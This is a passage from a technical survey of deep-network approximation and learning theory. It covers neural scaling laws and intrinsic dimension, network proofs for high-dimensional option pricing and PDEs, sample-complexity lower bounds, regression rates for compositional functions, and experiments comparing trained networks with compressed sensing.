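Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) again found in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* that 4/α matched the dimension for teacher networks, but they judged the relationship "less clear" for image classifiers on standard datasets. Two of their other experiments do support an explanation based on the inputs. Merging image classes into broader ones left the exponents unchanged, while adding noise to the images or switching datasets strongly affected them.

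They also showed that some exponents do not depend on k. If a network is already very wide, making it wider mainly reduces random variation around its infinite-width limit, and the excess loss falls with an exponent of 1 in the width, whatever the data. The chemistry models in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) seem to be an example, with an exponent of about 1 in model size but 0.54 in the amount of data. Only the data exponent is informative about k, and the 4/α rule suggests a value of about 7.4.

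In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) proved bounds for transformers, the architecture language models use. For Lipschitz targets on a k-dimensional manifold, the squared approximation error falls like W^(−2/k), and the squared error after a perfect fit to m samples falls like m^(−2/(k+2)). The constants still depend on the number of inputs d and the number of patches.

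They then trained models with 125 million weights on web pages, database code and simple children's stories. The loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.10 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the predictions. That margin is fairly wide, since their estimate of k = 15.6 for web text predicts an exponent of 0.114, and any k from about 13 to 19 would give an exponent within 0.02 of that.

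The prediction for model size was worse. With k = 15.6, the formula 2/k gives 0.13, but the observed exponent for GPT-2 is 0.076. (Havrilla and Liao describe their predictions as too low, but for GPT-2 their own numbers make the prediction too high.)

The two groups also disagree about the dimension of text. Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 using the last token of each of 10,000 passages (a token is a word or part of one), but about 7 using all the tokens in a single passage. Havrilla and Liao sampled 32 tokens per document and found between 13 and 20. Havrilla and Liao also use 2/k where Sharma and Kaplan use 4/k, because they assume less smoothness. Since both k and the numerator can vary this much, a match with one observed exponent is weak evidence.

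The observed exponent also varies between model families. Havrilla and Liao quote an exponent of 0.34 in model size for the Chinchilla language models, more than four times the GPT-2 figure. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) attributes the low GPT-2 value partly to large models that had too little training, and treats dimensions calculated from scaling exponents as order-of-magnitude estimates. An exponent measured on trained networks reflects limited data and imperfect optimisation as well as approximation error, so it can't directly test an approximation theorem.

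### Explanations without a manifold

Scaling laws can also arise if a task consists of many separate skills whose frequencies follow a power law. A larger model learns more of the rare skills, so the loss falls as a power of model size even though no smooth set is involved. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* derives both cases from one model of data based on percolation theory, which describes how random connections form clusters. In one regime the data break up into discrete subtasks, and in the other a single manifold dominates.

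*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more context. The formula has no free parameters and closely matches experiments with GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on Wikipedia text and TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. Havrilla and Liao's formula also succeeded on TinyStories, so a good match there doesn't settle whether intrinsic dimension is the cause.

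## Can deep networks solve equations in very high dimension without the curse?

Most of the dimension-free rates so far have a constant that can grow exponentially with d. Mathematicians have proved that networks meet the stricter standard for the solutions of certain differential equations, with a number of weights polynomial in both d and 1/ε. These equations describe how a function of d variables changes over time, and the network approximates that function at one later time.

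Grid-based solvers become impractical beyond a few dimensions. A review, *Deep Neural networks for solving high-dimensional parabolic partial differential equations* (2026), describes grid-free neural-network methods that approximate solutions in tens to thousands of dimensions. Experiments with these methods suggest that small networks are enough, but a theorem is needed to establish how network size must grow with the dimension d.

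### The price of an option on 100 stocks

Suppose a contract pays, one year from now, the amount by which the average price of d stocks exceeds a fixed level q. If the final prices are x₁, …, x_d, the payoff is

φ(x) = σ((x₁ + … + x_d)/d − q),

which is a single ReLU unit. Traders call this contract a basket call option. Its fair price u(t, x) depends on today's stock prices x and the time t that remains. In the Black–Scholes model, with interest rates set to zero, u satisfies

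∂u/∂t = ½ Σ_{i,j} ρ_ij β_i β_j x_i x_j · ∂²u/∂x_i∂x_j, with u(0, x) = φ(x).

Here β_i is the volatility of stock i, which measures how strongly its price fluctuates, and ρ_ij is the correlation between stocks i and j. The target is f(x) = u(1, x), the price with one year left.

*A proof that artificial neural networks overcome the curse of dimensionality* (Grohs, Hornung and colleagues, 2018) showed that a network can approximate f with a number of weights polynomial in d and 1/ε.

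### Turning random paths into weights

The proof has four steps.

1. **The price is an average.** By a classical result, the Feynman–Kac formula, f(x) is the expected payoff when the stock prices start at x and follow random paths for a year. In this model, a path multiplies the starting price of stock j by a random growth factor a_j that does not depend on x.
2. **A finite average is close.** If we simulate M independent paths and average their payoffs, the typical error is v/√M, where v is the standard deviation of the payoff. The dimension affects this error only through v.
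3. **One set of paths works for all x.** The growth factors don't depend on x, so we can reuse the same M paths for every starting point. The expected squared error is at most v²/M at each x, and therefore also after averaging over x. Some set of M paths must do at least as well as this expectation.
4. **A network can store the paths.** With those paths fixed, the approximation is

g(x) = (1/M) Σ_i σ((a_{i1}x₁ + … + a_{id}x_d)/d − q),

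where a_{ij} is the growth factor of stock j on path i. This is a ReLU network with M units, and the growth factors (divided by d) are its weights.

The second and third steps are the same as in Barron's sampling argument, with random paths in place of random waves.

For example, with 100 stocks priced between 0 and 1 and a volatility of 20% a year, the final average price has a standard deviation of at most 0.202, even if all the stocks move together. Applying σ cannot increase this standard deviation, so an error of 0.01 requires 409 paths, or about 42,000 weights. With 200 stocks, the number of paths stays the same and the number of weights roughly doubles.

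This network has only one hidden layer, so the example doesn't show that depth helps. Other payoffs need more layers. If the contract depends on the highest price instead of the average, the network has to compute a maximum of d numbers. It can do this by repeatedly taking the maximum of pairs, using max(a, b) = a + σ(b − a), and 100 stocks take seven rounds. The full network contains M copies of the payoff network side by side. Grohs and colleagues count M², or ε^(−4), weights up to a constant if the network is fully connected, but most of these are zero, and the number of nonzero weights grows only like ε^(−2).

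In the general theorem, the drift and volatility are affine functions of the prices (linear plus a constant). Each random path then sends x to Ax + b for some random matrix A and vector b, so the first layer of the payoff network can include this map. In other models, a path can be simulated in short time steps, each adding a small drift and a random shock that depend on the current prices. If small networks can compute the drift and volatility, a deep network can carry out the steps in sequence.

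### What the theorem assumes

Grohs and colleagues assume that ReLU networks can approximate the payoff φ with a number of weights polynomial in d and 1/ε. Some such condition is unavoidable, because the price approaches the payoff as the remaining time shrinks to zero. If φ were one of the hardest Lipschitz functions of 100 variables to approximate, the price a moment before expiry would be almost as hard. So the equation preserves efficient approximation when the payoff already allows it, but doesn't remove the curse of dimensionality from a difficult payoff.

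Drift and volatility must also satisfy a growth bound that is the same for every d. The constant in the theorem depends exponentially on the square of this bound and on the length of time, but not on d. In the example with 100 stocks, the paper's general formula gives about 10^18 paths, while the direct calculation gives 409. The general formula is very loose here because it has to cover every affine model with the same growth bound.

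The error is an average over inputs, which can make the task easier in high dimension. If the 100 prices are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, their average is close to 0.5 for nearly every input, so f hardly varies. A network that always outputs the same number can then have a root-mean-square error below 0.03, or below 0.01 with 1,000 stocks. The random-path argument covers more than this special case, since 409 paths are enough for any distribution of prices between 0 and 1, including one in which all the stocks rise and fall together. Bounding the uniform error needs a further argument, which Gonon and co-authors have given for the linear heat equation.

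Random sampling also limits the rate, since halving the error takes four times as many paths. Elbrächter (2021), in *Approximation capabilities of deep ReLU neural networks*, avoids it when the price has a more explicit formula. Suppose that d stocks move independently and a contract pays the amount by which the highest final price exceeds q. Its expected payoff is

∫_q^∞ (1 − P₁(c) · P₂(c) · … · P_d(c)) dc,

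where P_j(c) is the probability that stock j ends at or below c. Each P_j(c) depends on only one starting price, x_j. A ReLU network can approximate these one-variable functions, multiply them together and replace the integral with a weighted sum over well-chosen values of c. Its depth grows only logarithmically in d and 1/ε. The number of weights is polynomial in d and grows more slowly than any fixed power of 1/ε. Here depth does help, because it makes multiplication cheap.

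### Equations that contain their own solution

The Black–Scholes equation is linear, so one average is enough. Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and colleagues (2019), in *A proof that rectified deep neural networks overcome the curse of dimensionality*, gave the first such proof for a class of nonlinear equations, the semilinear heat equations

∂u/∂t = ½Δu + F(u), with u(0, x) = φ(x).

Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in each variable, and F is a Lipschitz function of one variable. Equations like this describe, for example, a substance that spreads out while it reacts. The solution satisfies

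u(t, x) = E[φ(x + B_t)] + ∫₀^t E[F(u(t − s, x + B_s))] ds,

where E denotes the average over random paths and B_s is the random displacement along a path after time s. The difficulty is that u appears on the right-hand side too. To evaluate it at one point, we need its values along all the paths that start there, each of those values needs further paths, and so on.

One way to proceed is to start from the guess U₀ = 0, insert it on the right to obtain a better guess U₁, and repeat. If every round used enough paths for the final accuracy, the total would grow like ε^(−2n) after n rounds. The *multilevel Picard* method avoids this by splitting the nonlinear term into

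F(U₀) + [F(U₁) − F(U₀)] + … + [F(U_{n−1}) − F(U_{n−2})].

The later differences take a lot of computation to evaluate, but they are small, so a rough average of them is enough. The method uses M^n samples for the first term, M^(n−1) for the second and only M for the last. With n = M, the total number of samples grows only slightly faster than ε^(−2).

Once we fix the random choices, the nested average consists of additions and copies of φ and F. A ReLU network can therefore approximate it if ReLU networks can approximate φ and F. The same argument as before shows that some set of random choices gives an error no larger than the average error. The nesting places F inside F up to n times, and n grows as ε shrinks, so the network gets deeper.

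The constants don't depend on d, but they can be enormous. The error bound contains the factor

e^(M/2) · (1 + 2Kt)^n / M^(n/2),

where K is the Lipschitz constant of F. For Kt = 1 and n = M, this factor is above 1 until M reaches 25. At that point, the first term alone requires 25^25 samples, or about 10^35. This still meets the stricter standard for breaking the curse.

Later papers extend the result to other equations. *Rectified deep neural networks overcome the curse of dimensionality* (2024) covers semilinear heat equations in which F also depends on the gradient of u. *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) covers Bellman equations, which define the value of the best decisions in a random process.

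Until recently, the theorems for semilinear heat equations covered only feedforward networks. Mukhammadiev and Salimova (2026), in *Residual neural networks overcome the curse of dimensionality for semilinear heat equations*, proved one for residual networks, in which a shortcut adds each block's input to its output. Their network carries x and a running total from block to block, adding each term of the nested average to the total. Because the shortcuts carry these values, the units don't need to copy a number exactly, as ReLU units can, and S-shaped units also work. If φ is a sum of one-variable functions of weighted sums of the inputs, the network needs about d^4 · ε^(−3) parameters, up to an arbitrarily small increase in both exponents, so doubling the dimension multiplies the size by about 16.

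### Cheap parts with many inputs

These proofs reuse a few operations, including sums, maxima, products and functions of one variable. Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2019), in *Efficient Approximation of High-dimensional Functions With Neural Networks*, turn this reuse into a general method. They define a catalog network as a network whose layers can use any functions from a fixed list, the catalog, in place of σ. If ReLU networks can approximate every function in the catalog efficiently, they can also approximate the catalog networks efficiently under suitable conditions.

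The compositional functions of Poggio and his co-authors have parts with few inputs, because approximating a generic smooth function of many inputs takes a very large network. A catalog may contain parts with many inputs as long as each has some specific property that lets a small network approximate it. For example, a network can compute the maximum of d numbers exactly with d − 1 pairwise maxima. It can approximate the product of d numbers with d − 1 approximate multiplications, each needing a subnetwork whose size grows only like ln(1/ε). Cheridito and colleagues obtain polynomial bounds for several combinations of such parts with one-variable Lipschitz functions, and for certain networks built from Gaussian bumps.

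A composition can be longer when its parts magnify errors less, as with trees and chains. Multiplying d numbers between −1 and 1 can increase the largest error in them by a factor of d, but taking their maximum never increases it. A network of moderate size can therefore approximate even a long composition of maxima and one-variable functions with slope at most 1.

For some high-dimensional targets, depth is essential. *Lower bounds for artificial neural network approximations* (2021) concerns a sequence of functions, one for each d, that sufficiently deep networks approximate with polynomially many weights. A network with L hidden layers whose weights are at most polynomially large needs a number of weights of order

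exp(d/(20(L + 1)))

to get an error of 1/2 or less, up to factors polynomial in d. This is exponential in a power of d unless the depth grows almost in proportion to d.

The bound is weak at moderate dimensions. With one hidden layer and d = 100, the exponential is about 12, and the other factors reduce the bound to less than one weight. At d = 2,000, the exponential is about 5 × 10^21. The theorem also doesn't apply to some targets in this section, such as the basket call, which has a single hidden layer.

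### Learning prices from simulated paths

The theorem of Grohs and colleagues guarantees only that good weights exist, but here we can find them without training. By Markov's inequality, a random set of paths has a squared error of at most twice the average with probability at least one half. So for the basket call on 100 stocks, if we simulate 817 paths and write their growth factors into the network, the error is at most 0.01 with probability at least one half. Constructing the weights this way uses the equation and the payoff.

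Berner, Grohs and Jentzen's *Analysis of the generalization error* (2018) studies learned weights instead. The training data are pairs (X, Y), where X is a random list of starting prices and Y is the payoff at the end of one simulated path from X. A single payoff is a very noisy estimate of the price, but the function that minimises the expected squared difference from Y is the average of Y for each X, which is exactly f. Researchers call this the deep Kolmogorov method, and *Error analysis for the deep Kolmogorov method* (2025) is a more recent study of it.

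This setting avoids several difficulties of ordinary machine learning. The data distribution is known, the samples are independent, and a computer can generate as many as needed. The approximation theorem also guarantees that a small network close to f exists.

For a put option, which pays out when a weighted sum of the prices is low, Berner and colleagues capped the payoff and gave explicit bounds. Converted to a root-mean-square error of ε, and ignoring a logarithm, they are

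m of order d² · ε^(−8) samples and W of order d² · ε^(−4) weights,

for a network with two hidden layers. Both are polynomial, but halving the error multiplies the bound on the number of samples by 256. The direct construction needs only four times as many paths.

The sample bound applies to the network with the smallest squared error on the training data, among all networks of the chosen size with bounded weights. Berner and colleagues don't account for the computation needed to find that network. In practice, people use stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step using a few samples at a time, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it gets close to the minimum. Proofs that it does tended to need strong assumptions, such as near-linearity or an extremely large number of weights, which Berner and colleagues chose not to make.

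## How many samples are needed to find good weights?

The sample bound for option prices assumes that training finds the best fit to the data. To separate the need for data from the difficulty of training, suppose an algorithm can use any method and run for any length of time, but its only information about the target f is the value of f at m points. If m must still grow exponentially with d, no improvement in training can remove the curse.

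Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, studied this problem for targets that small ReLU networks approximate well. They fix a number α > 0 and a limit on the depth. A function on the unit cube with values between −1 and 1 belongs to their class if, for every W, some ReLU network within the depth limit and with at most W nonzero weights approximates it with a uniform error of at most W^(−α). An error of ε therefore takes about ε^(−1/α) weights in any dimension. If we count only weights, the class breaks the curse by definition, even by the stricter standard.

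The sample rate is the largest power β for which some algorithm guarantees an error of order m^(−β) on the whole class. The algorithm may pick its sample points at random. The difference between α and β is the theory-to-practice gap, a term Ben Adcock and Nick Dexter coined for a shortfall they had seen in experiments.

### Spikes between the samples

A small network can compute a very narrow spike. For each coordinate, take a tent t_j(x_j) that equals 1 at some point y_j and falls to 0 at a distance δ on either side. Then

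σ(t₁(x₁) + … + t_d(x_d) − (d − 1))

equals 1 at the point y and 0 wherever any coordinate is more than δ away from it. For d = 10, this takes two hidden layers, 31 units and 92 nonzero weights, however small δ is. Only the size of the weights changes, because a narrower tent has steeper sides.

Suppose α = 2 and the weights can be as large as we like. If we scale the spike down to a height of 92^(−2), or about 0.0001, it belongs to the class, because a network with 92 weights computes it exactly and the zero function is accurate enough for any smaller W. For any m sample points, some spike falls between them if δ is small enough. As with the tents earlier, no algorithm can distinguish this spike from its negative, so no number of samples guarantees a uniform error below 0.0001.

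Limiting the weights helps, because a steep spike then needs a larger network. With weights of at most 1, a network can multiply a number by n by copying it to n units and adding up the results, which takes 2n weights. Repeating this through L hidden layers gives a slope of order W^s, where s is (L + 1)/2 rounded down, and Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that the slope cannot be much larger. A spike of height h in the class can have about h^(−1/α) weights, so its slope h/δ can reach h^(−s/α). Solving for h gives

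h = δ^(α/(α + s)).

With m samples in d dimensions, gaps of width about m^(−1/d) always remain. A spike that fits into such a gap has a height of order m^(−β), where

β = (1/d) · α/(α + s).

This is the exact sample rate for the uniform error when L ≥ 2. If the weights are allowed to grow like W^θ, we add θ(L + 1) to s. A regular grid of sample points already achieves the rate. Two functions in the class that agree on the grid are both close to networks with W weights. The limit on the slope keeps those networks close to each other between grid points.

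For ten variables, three hidden layers and α = 2, s is 2 and the rate is 1/20. Grohs and Voigtlaender count the output as a layer, so this network has depth 4 in their notation. The table compares what is needed to make the error ten times smaller when d = 10 and the weights are at most 1.

| α | Hidden layers allowed | Sample rate | Factor for weights | Factor for samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
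| 2 | 3 | 1/20 | about 3 | 10^20 |
| 2 | 9 | 1/35 | about 3 | 10^35 |
| 10 | 3 | 1/12 | about 1.3 | 10^12 |
| 2 | no limit | 0 | about 3 | no finite factor |

The sample rate never exceeds 1/d, however large α is, so the number of samples grows at least like ε^(−d). Allowing more layers lowers the rate, because the class then contains steeper spikes. With no limit on depth, the guaranteed error doesn't fall like m^(−c) for any c > 0.

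Classical smoothness classes have no comparable gap. Polynomials of degree n have about n^d coefficients and approximate a function with r bounded derivatives to within about n^(−r), which is a rate of r/d in the number of coefficients. An algorithm can reach the same rate from samples, and the metric entropy of the smoothness class also gives r/d. For the network class, the entropy is far smaller than the number of samples suggests. As long as the depth and the weights grow slowly with W, about ε^(−1/α) bits can describe any member, up to logarithmic factors. But choosing those bits requires knowing where the spike is, and a sample that misses the spike rules out only one small region.

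### The mean-square error is much easier

A narrow spike hardly affects the mean-square error (here, as before, the root of the average squared error). For this error, Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that the sample rate is at least

1/(2 + 2/α)

in every dimension, provided that the depth grows no faster than a power of log W and the weights no faster than a power of W. For α = 2 the rate is at least 1/3, so a tenfold smaller error takes at most about 1,000 times as many samples, compared with 10^20 for the uniform error.

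The reason is that the class has low entropy. We can list a moderate number of candidate functions, one of which is close to the target, and keep the candidate that best fits the samples. A candidate with a large mean-square error differs from the target either noticeably over a sizeable part of the cube or greatly over a smaller part, so random samples are likely to reveal the error. The number of samples needed to rule out all the bad candidates grows with the logarithm of how many bad candidates there are. But searching the list could take exponentially long, and Grohs and Voigtlaender stress that their theorem does not provide an efficient algorithm.

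Very large α does not raise the rate far above 1/2. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, proved a bound for every way of averaging the error. If we average |f(x) − g(x)|^p over the cube and take the p-th root, the sample rate is at most

1/p + (1/d) · α/(α + s),

which is always below 1/p + 1/d. Setting p = 2 gives the mean-square error, and letting p grow without limit gives the uniform error and the earlier formula. In the example with ten variables, three hidden layers and α = 2, the bound for the mean-square error is 0.55. Together with the lower bound of 1/3, this means that a tenfold smaller error takes between about 66 and 1,000 times as many samples. The 2021 paper's upper bound on the rate was 1, which would have allowed a factor of only 10.

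The proof places one spike at random. Cubes that extend m^(−1/d)/4 in every direction around each of the m samples together cover at most 2^(−d) of the unit cube. A narrow enough spike therefore misses every sample with a probability of at least 1 − 2^(−d), which is more than 99.9% for d = 10. If its sign is also random, the algorithm cannot determine the sign from the samples. The spike fills a fraction of the unit cube of order 1/m, which accounts for the term 1/p, and the limit on its height accounts for the rest. Nobody knows whether the second term is necessary. In 100 dimensions it hardly matters, since the rate for the mean-square error is at most 0.51.

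Grohs and colleagues also extend the result to neural operators, networks that take a whole function as input instead of a list of d numbers. In this case the 1/d term disappears, and the sample rate is at most 1/p.

### A network with 11,000 weights

These rates describe what happens as ε shrinks towards zero, and the spike in the first example was only 0.0001 high. A slow rate might therefore matter only at accuracies that nobody needs. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, gave a bound with explicit constants. Their targets are all ReLU networks with d inputs, L ≥ 2 hidden layers of width up to 3d, and weights between −c and c. Any algorithm that guarantees a uniform error of 1/1024 on all of these targets needs at least

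(2 · c^(L+1) · (3d)^(L−1))^d

samples. Their example has d = 15, c = 2 and seven layers, or six hidden layers plus the output. The bound is then about 10^160 samples, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A fully connected network of this size has just 11,116 weights.

The bound holds even if each sample point is chosen based on the values seen so far. The number of samples needed is so large mainly because these networks can be extremely steep. With 45 units per layer and weights of up to 2, the slope along a single coordinate can reach about 10^12.

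Stronger limits on the weights greatly reduce the lower bound. If the squared weights in each layer sum to at most 4, and so do the squared constant terms, the paper's general formula gives about 7 × 10^15 samples. If both sums are at most 1, it gives less than one sample and so rules out nothing. The exponential growth with d returns at smaller ε, but at this accuracy the bound doesn't show that strongly regularised networks are hard to learn. The lower bound is also far below the paper's upper bound, which is about 10^243 samples in the original example. Berner and colleagues conjecture that neither bound is optimal.

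For the mean-square error, learning the same kind of network takes a moderate number of samples. If the outputs are bounded, standard results give a number of order

W · L · ln W · ε^(−4),

up to logarithmic factors. The factor W · L · ln W comes from Bartlett and colleagues' bound on the VC dimension, which carries over to networks with real-valued outputs. It is about 620,000 in the example.

Berner and colleagues also looked for missed spikes in practice. They generated random "teacher" networks with one or three inputs, sampled each at between 100 and 100,000 points, and trained "student" networks on the samples, in 8,640 runs altogether. The uniform error was clearly larger than the average errors, and with one input it seemed to stop falling as the number of samples grew. In one case with 100 samples, spikes in the teacher that no sample had hit raised the uniform error to 0.0027, while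 the mean-square error was 0.00039. In a separate demonstration with 1,000 samples of a smooth but wavy function of one variable, the average absolute error was 0.0028 and the largest error was 0.19.

The experiments confirm the mechanism, but they use at most three input dimensions, so they can't test the exponential dependence on d. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that every algorithm does badly on some target, and Berner and colleagues leave open whether such targets are typical.

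### Learning smooth and compositional functions from noisy data

Statisticians usually study a different problem, called nonparametric regression. The algorithm receives m random inputs X, each with a value Y = f(X) + noise, and must estimate f with a small mean-square error. The target f satisfies a smoothness condition that rules out tall, narrow spikes.

Charles Stone determined the best possible rate for functions with r bounded derivatives in 1982. The average squared error of the best method falls like m^(−2r/(2r+d)), and no method can improve on this power for the whole class. Statisticians call it the minimax rate. In terms of the mean-square error, it takes about

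ε^(−(2 + d/r))

samples to reach ε. The 2 is the cost of averaging out the noise, and d/r is the familiar exponent of the curse. With r = 2, a tenfold smaller error takes 10^7 times as many samples for d = 10 and 10^52 times as many for d = 100.

Deep ReLU networks can match this rate up to logarithms. Tang (2025), in *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, proves it for fully connected networks from a bound by Farrell and colleagues. Let ε₀ be the largest uniform error that the architecture's best weights leave on the smoothness class. With high probability, the network that best fits the data has an average squared error of at most a constant times

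(W · L · ln W · ln m)/m + ε₀²,

plus a much smaller term. The first part measures how far the noise can mislead a network of this size, and it grows with W. Yarotsky's construction reaches ε₀ with about ε₀^(−d/r) weights in few layers. Making the two parts equal then gives Stone's rate.

The same formula explains why the double rate doesn't save any samples. A very deep network of fixed width needs only about ε₀^(−d/(2r)) weights, but it has about as many layers as weights, so the product W · L is again ε₀^(−d/r).

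Deep networks can avoid the curse only if the target function has more structure. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) proves that sparse deep ReLU networks reach the minimax rate for compositional functions, up to logarithmic factors. It also shows that wavelet methods, which represent a function as a sum of localised waves from a fixed list, converge more slowly on these functions. This proves an advantage for deep networks over a standard method, which the tree theorem alone does not.

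Schmidt-Hieber's theorem limits how many weights may be nonzero but doesn't specify which ones, so fitting the network also involves choosing its connections. Kohler and Langer (2020), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression estimates*, removed this complication. Suppose that the target is a composition of Lipschitz parts, and that each part has k inputs and r bounded derivatives, where k and r may differ from part to part. The fully connected network that best fits the data has an expected squared error of at most

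C · (ln m)^6 · m^(−2r/(2r+k)),

where k and r belong to the part that gives the slowest rate. This is the part with the largest ratio k/r, just as in the approximation theorem for compositional functions.

For a target with 100 inputs and Lipschitz parts (r = 1), the number of samples needed grows like ε^(−4), ignoring logarithms, if every part has two inputs. If a single part has ten inputs, the number grows like ε^(−12), however simple the other parts are. Without any compositional structure, it grows like ε^(−102).

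The network can be wide, with about log m layers, or have a fixed width and many layers. Either way, the best size depends on k and r, which are usually unknown, so Kohler and Langer suggest fitting networks of several sizes to one part of the data and keeping the one that does best on the rest. We don't need to know how the function's parts fit together, because the best fit over all weights will be accurate whatever the arrangement is. So the unknown graph, which was a problem in the theory of compositional functions, isn't an obstacle if we consider only the number of samples.

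C doesn't depend on m, but it can depend on d and on how the parts are arranged, so the theorem establishes a dimension-free exponent without meeting the stricter standard. The logarithms also make the bound weak in practice. For two-input Lipschitz parts, (ln m)^6 · m^(−1/2) doesn't fall below 1 until m reaches about 10^20.

### When there are more weights than samples

The regression theorems require fewer weights (W) than samples (m), since otherwise the term W/m is too large. Many modern networks have far more weights than training examples. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) replace the limit on W with a limit on the size of the weights. For each layer, they add up the squares of the weights and constant terms, add 1, and take the square root. The output layer has no constant terms, and they don't add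 1 to its sum. They then multiply the results for all layers. If this product is at most κ, the estimation error is of order κ/√m, however wide the network is.

It remains to show that networks with small κ can approximate the target. Huang and colleagues prove this for compositional functions by using wide networks with few layers, since κ multiplies with every layer. They then choose κ to balance the two errors. For a binary tree of Lipschitz parts with d inputs, their bound on the number of samples is of order

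ε^(−(12·log₂ d + 4)).

The exponent grows only with log₂ d, so for large d this improves on ε^(−(2+d)), the rate for general Lipschitz functions. But for d = 8 the rate is ε^(−40), which is worse than both the ε^(−4) in Kohler and Langer's theorem and the ε^(−10) from ignoring the tree. Among powers of two, d = 128 is the smallest for which using the tree in this way gives a better exponent than ignoring it.

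Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are slower than the classical ones and may not be the best possible. Their theorem shows that a network can have more weights than samples and still avoid exponential growth in d, but the rates are too slow to explain why large networks learn well from realistic amounts of data.

### Which error, and which targets?

The negative and positive results on learning differ in both the error measure and the class of targets. The table gives the order of the number of samples needed, ignoring logarithms and constants that don't depend on ε. The formulas for the uniform error assume exact values of f.

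| Targets | Uniform error | Mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| r bounded derivatives | ε^(−d/r) | ε^(−(2 + d/r)), noisy values |
| Approximation rate α, weights at most 1, L hidden layers | ε^(−d(1 + s/α)) | at most ε^(−(2 + 2/α)), exact values |
| Trees of two-input Lipschitz parts | at least (2ε)^(−d) | at most ε^(−4), noisy values |

The entry for trees under the uniform error follows from the tent argument at the start. The tent of height 0.1 that fits between samples is

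min(t₁(x₁), t₂(x₂), …, t_d(x_d)), where t_j(x_j) = σ(0.1 − |x_j − y_j|).

A tree can compute this minimum by taking the minimum of two numbers at a time, which is a Lipschitz function. So each of these tents is a compositional function with two-input parts, and the same argument applies to trees. Guaranteeing a uniform error below 0.1 in 20 variables therefore requires at least 95 trillion samples, even if we know the target is a tree and can choose the sample points. A small network can compute each tent, but its weights encode the tent's position, which can't be determined from the samples. This problem doesn't arise under the mean-square error, because such a tent contributes less than 10^(−9) to it.

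The choice of error determines whether the curse returns for trees, but it matters much less for general smooth functions, since d/r appears in both columns. Having many derivatives can help under either error, because any narrow bump in the function must then be very low.

The uniform error matters when the network has to be safe on every input, or when it is used on inputs from a different distribution than the training data. Berner and colleagues give as examples face recognition for security and the numerical solution of differential equations. Additional information about the target can also change how many samples are needed. For the basket option, the Black–Scholes equation and the payoff were enough to write down good weights directly.

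The favourable theorems for networks leave out computing time. Schmidt-Hieber, Kohler and Langer, Tang, and Huang and colleagues all analyse a network that minimises, or very nearly minimises, the training loss within its class. Finding that minimum is NP-complete for some architectures, as Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 for a network with three units. For the functions with secret keys discussed earlier, a moderate number of samples is enough to identify a good mean-square approximation, but finding one efficiently would break the code.

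## Do trained networks reach the accuracy that the constructions promise?

Trained networks usually fall well short of the promised accuracy on smooth targets, even in one variable. The cause may be approximation, estimation or optimisation error, and we can often tell which by experiment. If we can construct an accurate network of similar size, approximation error isn't the problem, and if another method succeeds with the same samples, the data aren't the problem either.

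### Trained networks against polynomials

Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, trained fully connected ReLU networks on functions of one to eight variables. They used up to about 1,000 random, noise-free samples and repeated each test on 20 sets of samples. The networks ranged from one hidden layer of 20 units to 20 layers of 800. The training algorithm was Adam, a form of stochastic gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

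The benchmark was compressed sensing, which represents f as a combination of about 3,000 fixed polynomials. It fits the coefficients to the samples while keeping a weighted sum of their absolute values small. This favours combinations with few large coefficients, so the method can work with far fewer samples than coefficients.

| Target | d | Best trained networks | Compressed sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
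| log(sin(100x) + 2) + sin(10x) | 1 | level with compressed sensing at about 700 samples | level with the networks |
| exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x_d)/(8d)) | 8 | about 3 correct digits | nearly 8 correct digits |
| a less smooth function, uneven in its variables | 8 | error of about 0.004 | error of about 0.02 |
| 1 if x₁ + … + x_d ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | 2 and 4 | at most 2 correct digits | no convergence |

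The comparison slightly favours compressed sensing, because Adcock and Dexter set its error tolerance using the true coefficients, which are unknown in practice. Even so, five digits is a large gap for the exponential of cosines. Training is the remaining explanation, because the samples contained enough information for compressed sensing to succeed, and the function consists of eight cosines, a sum and an exponential, all of which small deep ReLU networks can approximate.

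Part of the gap comes from the stopping rule. Most runs used single precision and stopped once the average squared error on the samples fell to 5 × 10^(−7), which corresponds to a typical error of 0.0007, or about three digits. Some runs on other targets used double precision and a limit of 5 × 10^(−16), which corresponds to an error of about 2 × 10^(−8) at the sample points, but Adcock and Dexter report that these networks also typically had no more than four correct digits. When a network fits the samples this closely and is still wrong elsewhere, the optimiser has succeeded in minimising the loss. Many networks fit the samples, and the loss does not favour the ones that are accurate elsewhere. One network with 20 layers of 200 units met the single-precision limit and still had a spike between the samples.

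Trained networks fail on the jump function for a different reason. In one dimension, a ramp of slope A centred on the jump has a relative error of 1/√(12A), so three correct digits require a slope of about 83,000. Adcock and Dexter observed that the trained weights never grew large enough for high accuracy, and suggested that small initial weights and shrinking step sizes were the cause. This is plausible for shallow networks, but a path through ten hidden layers multiplies eleven weights, so weights of 2.8 are enough for this slope. The lack of large individual weights therefore can't fully explain the failure in deep networks.

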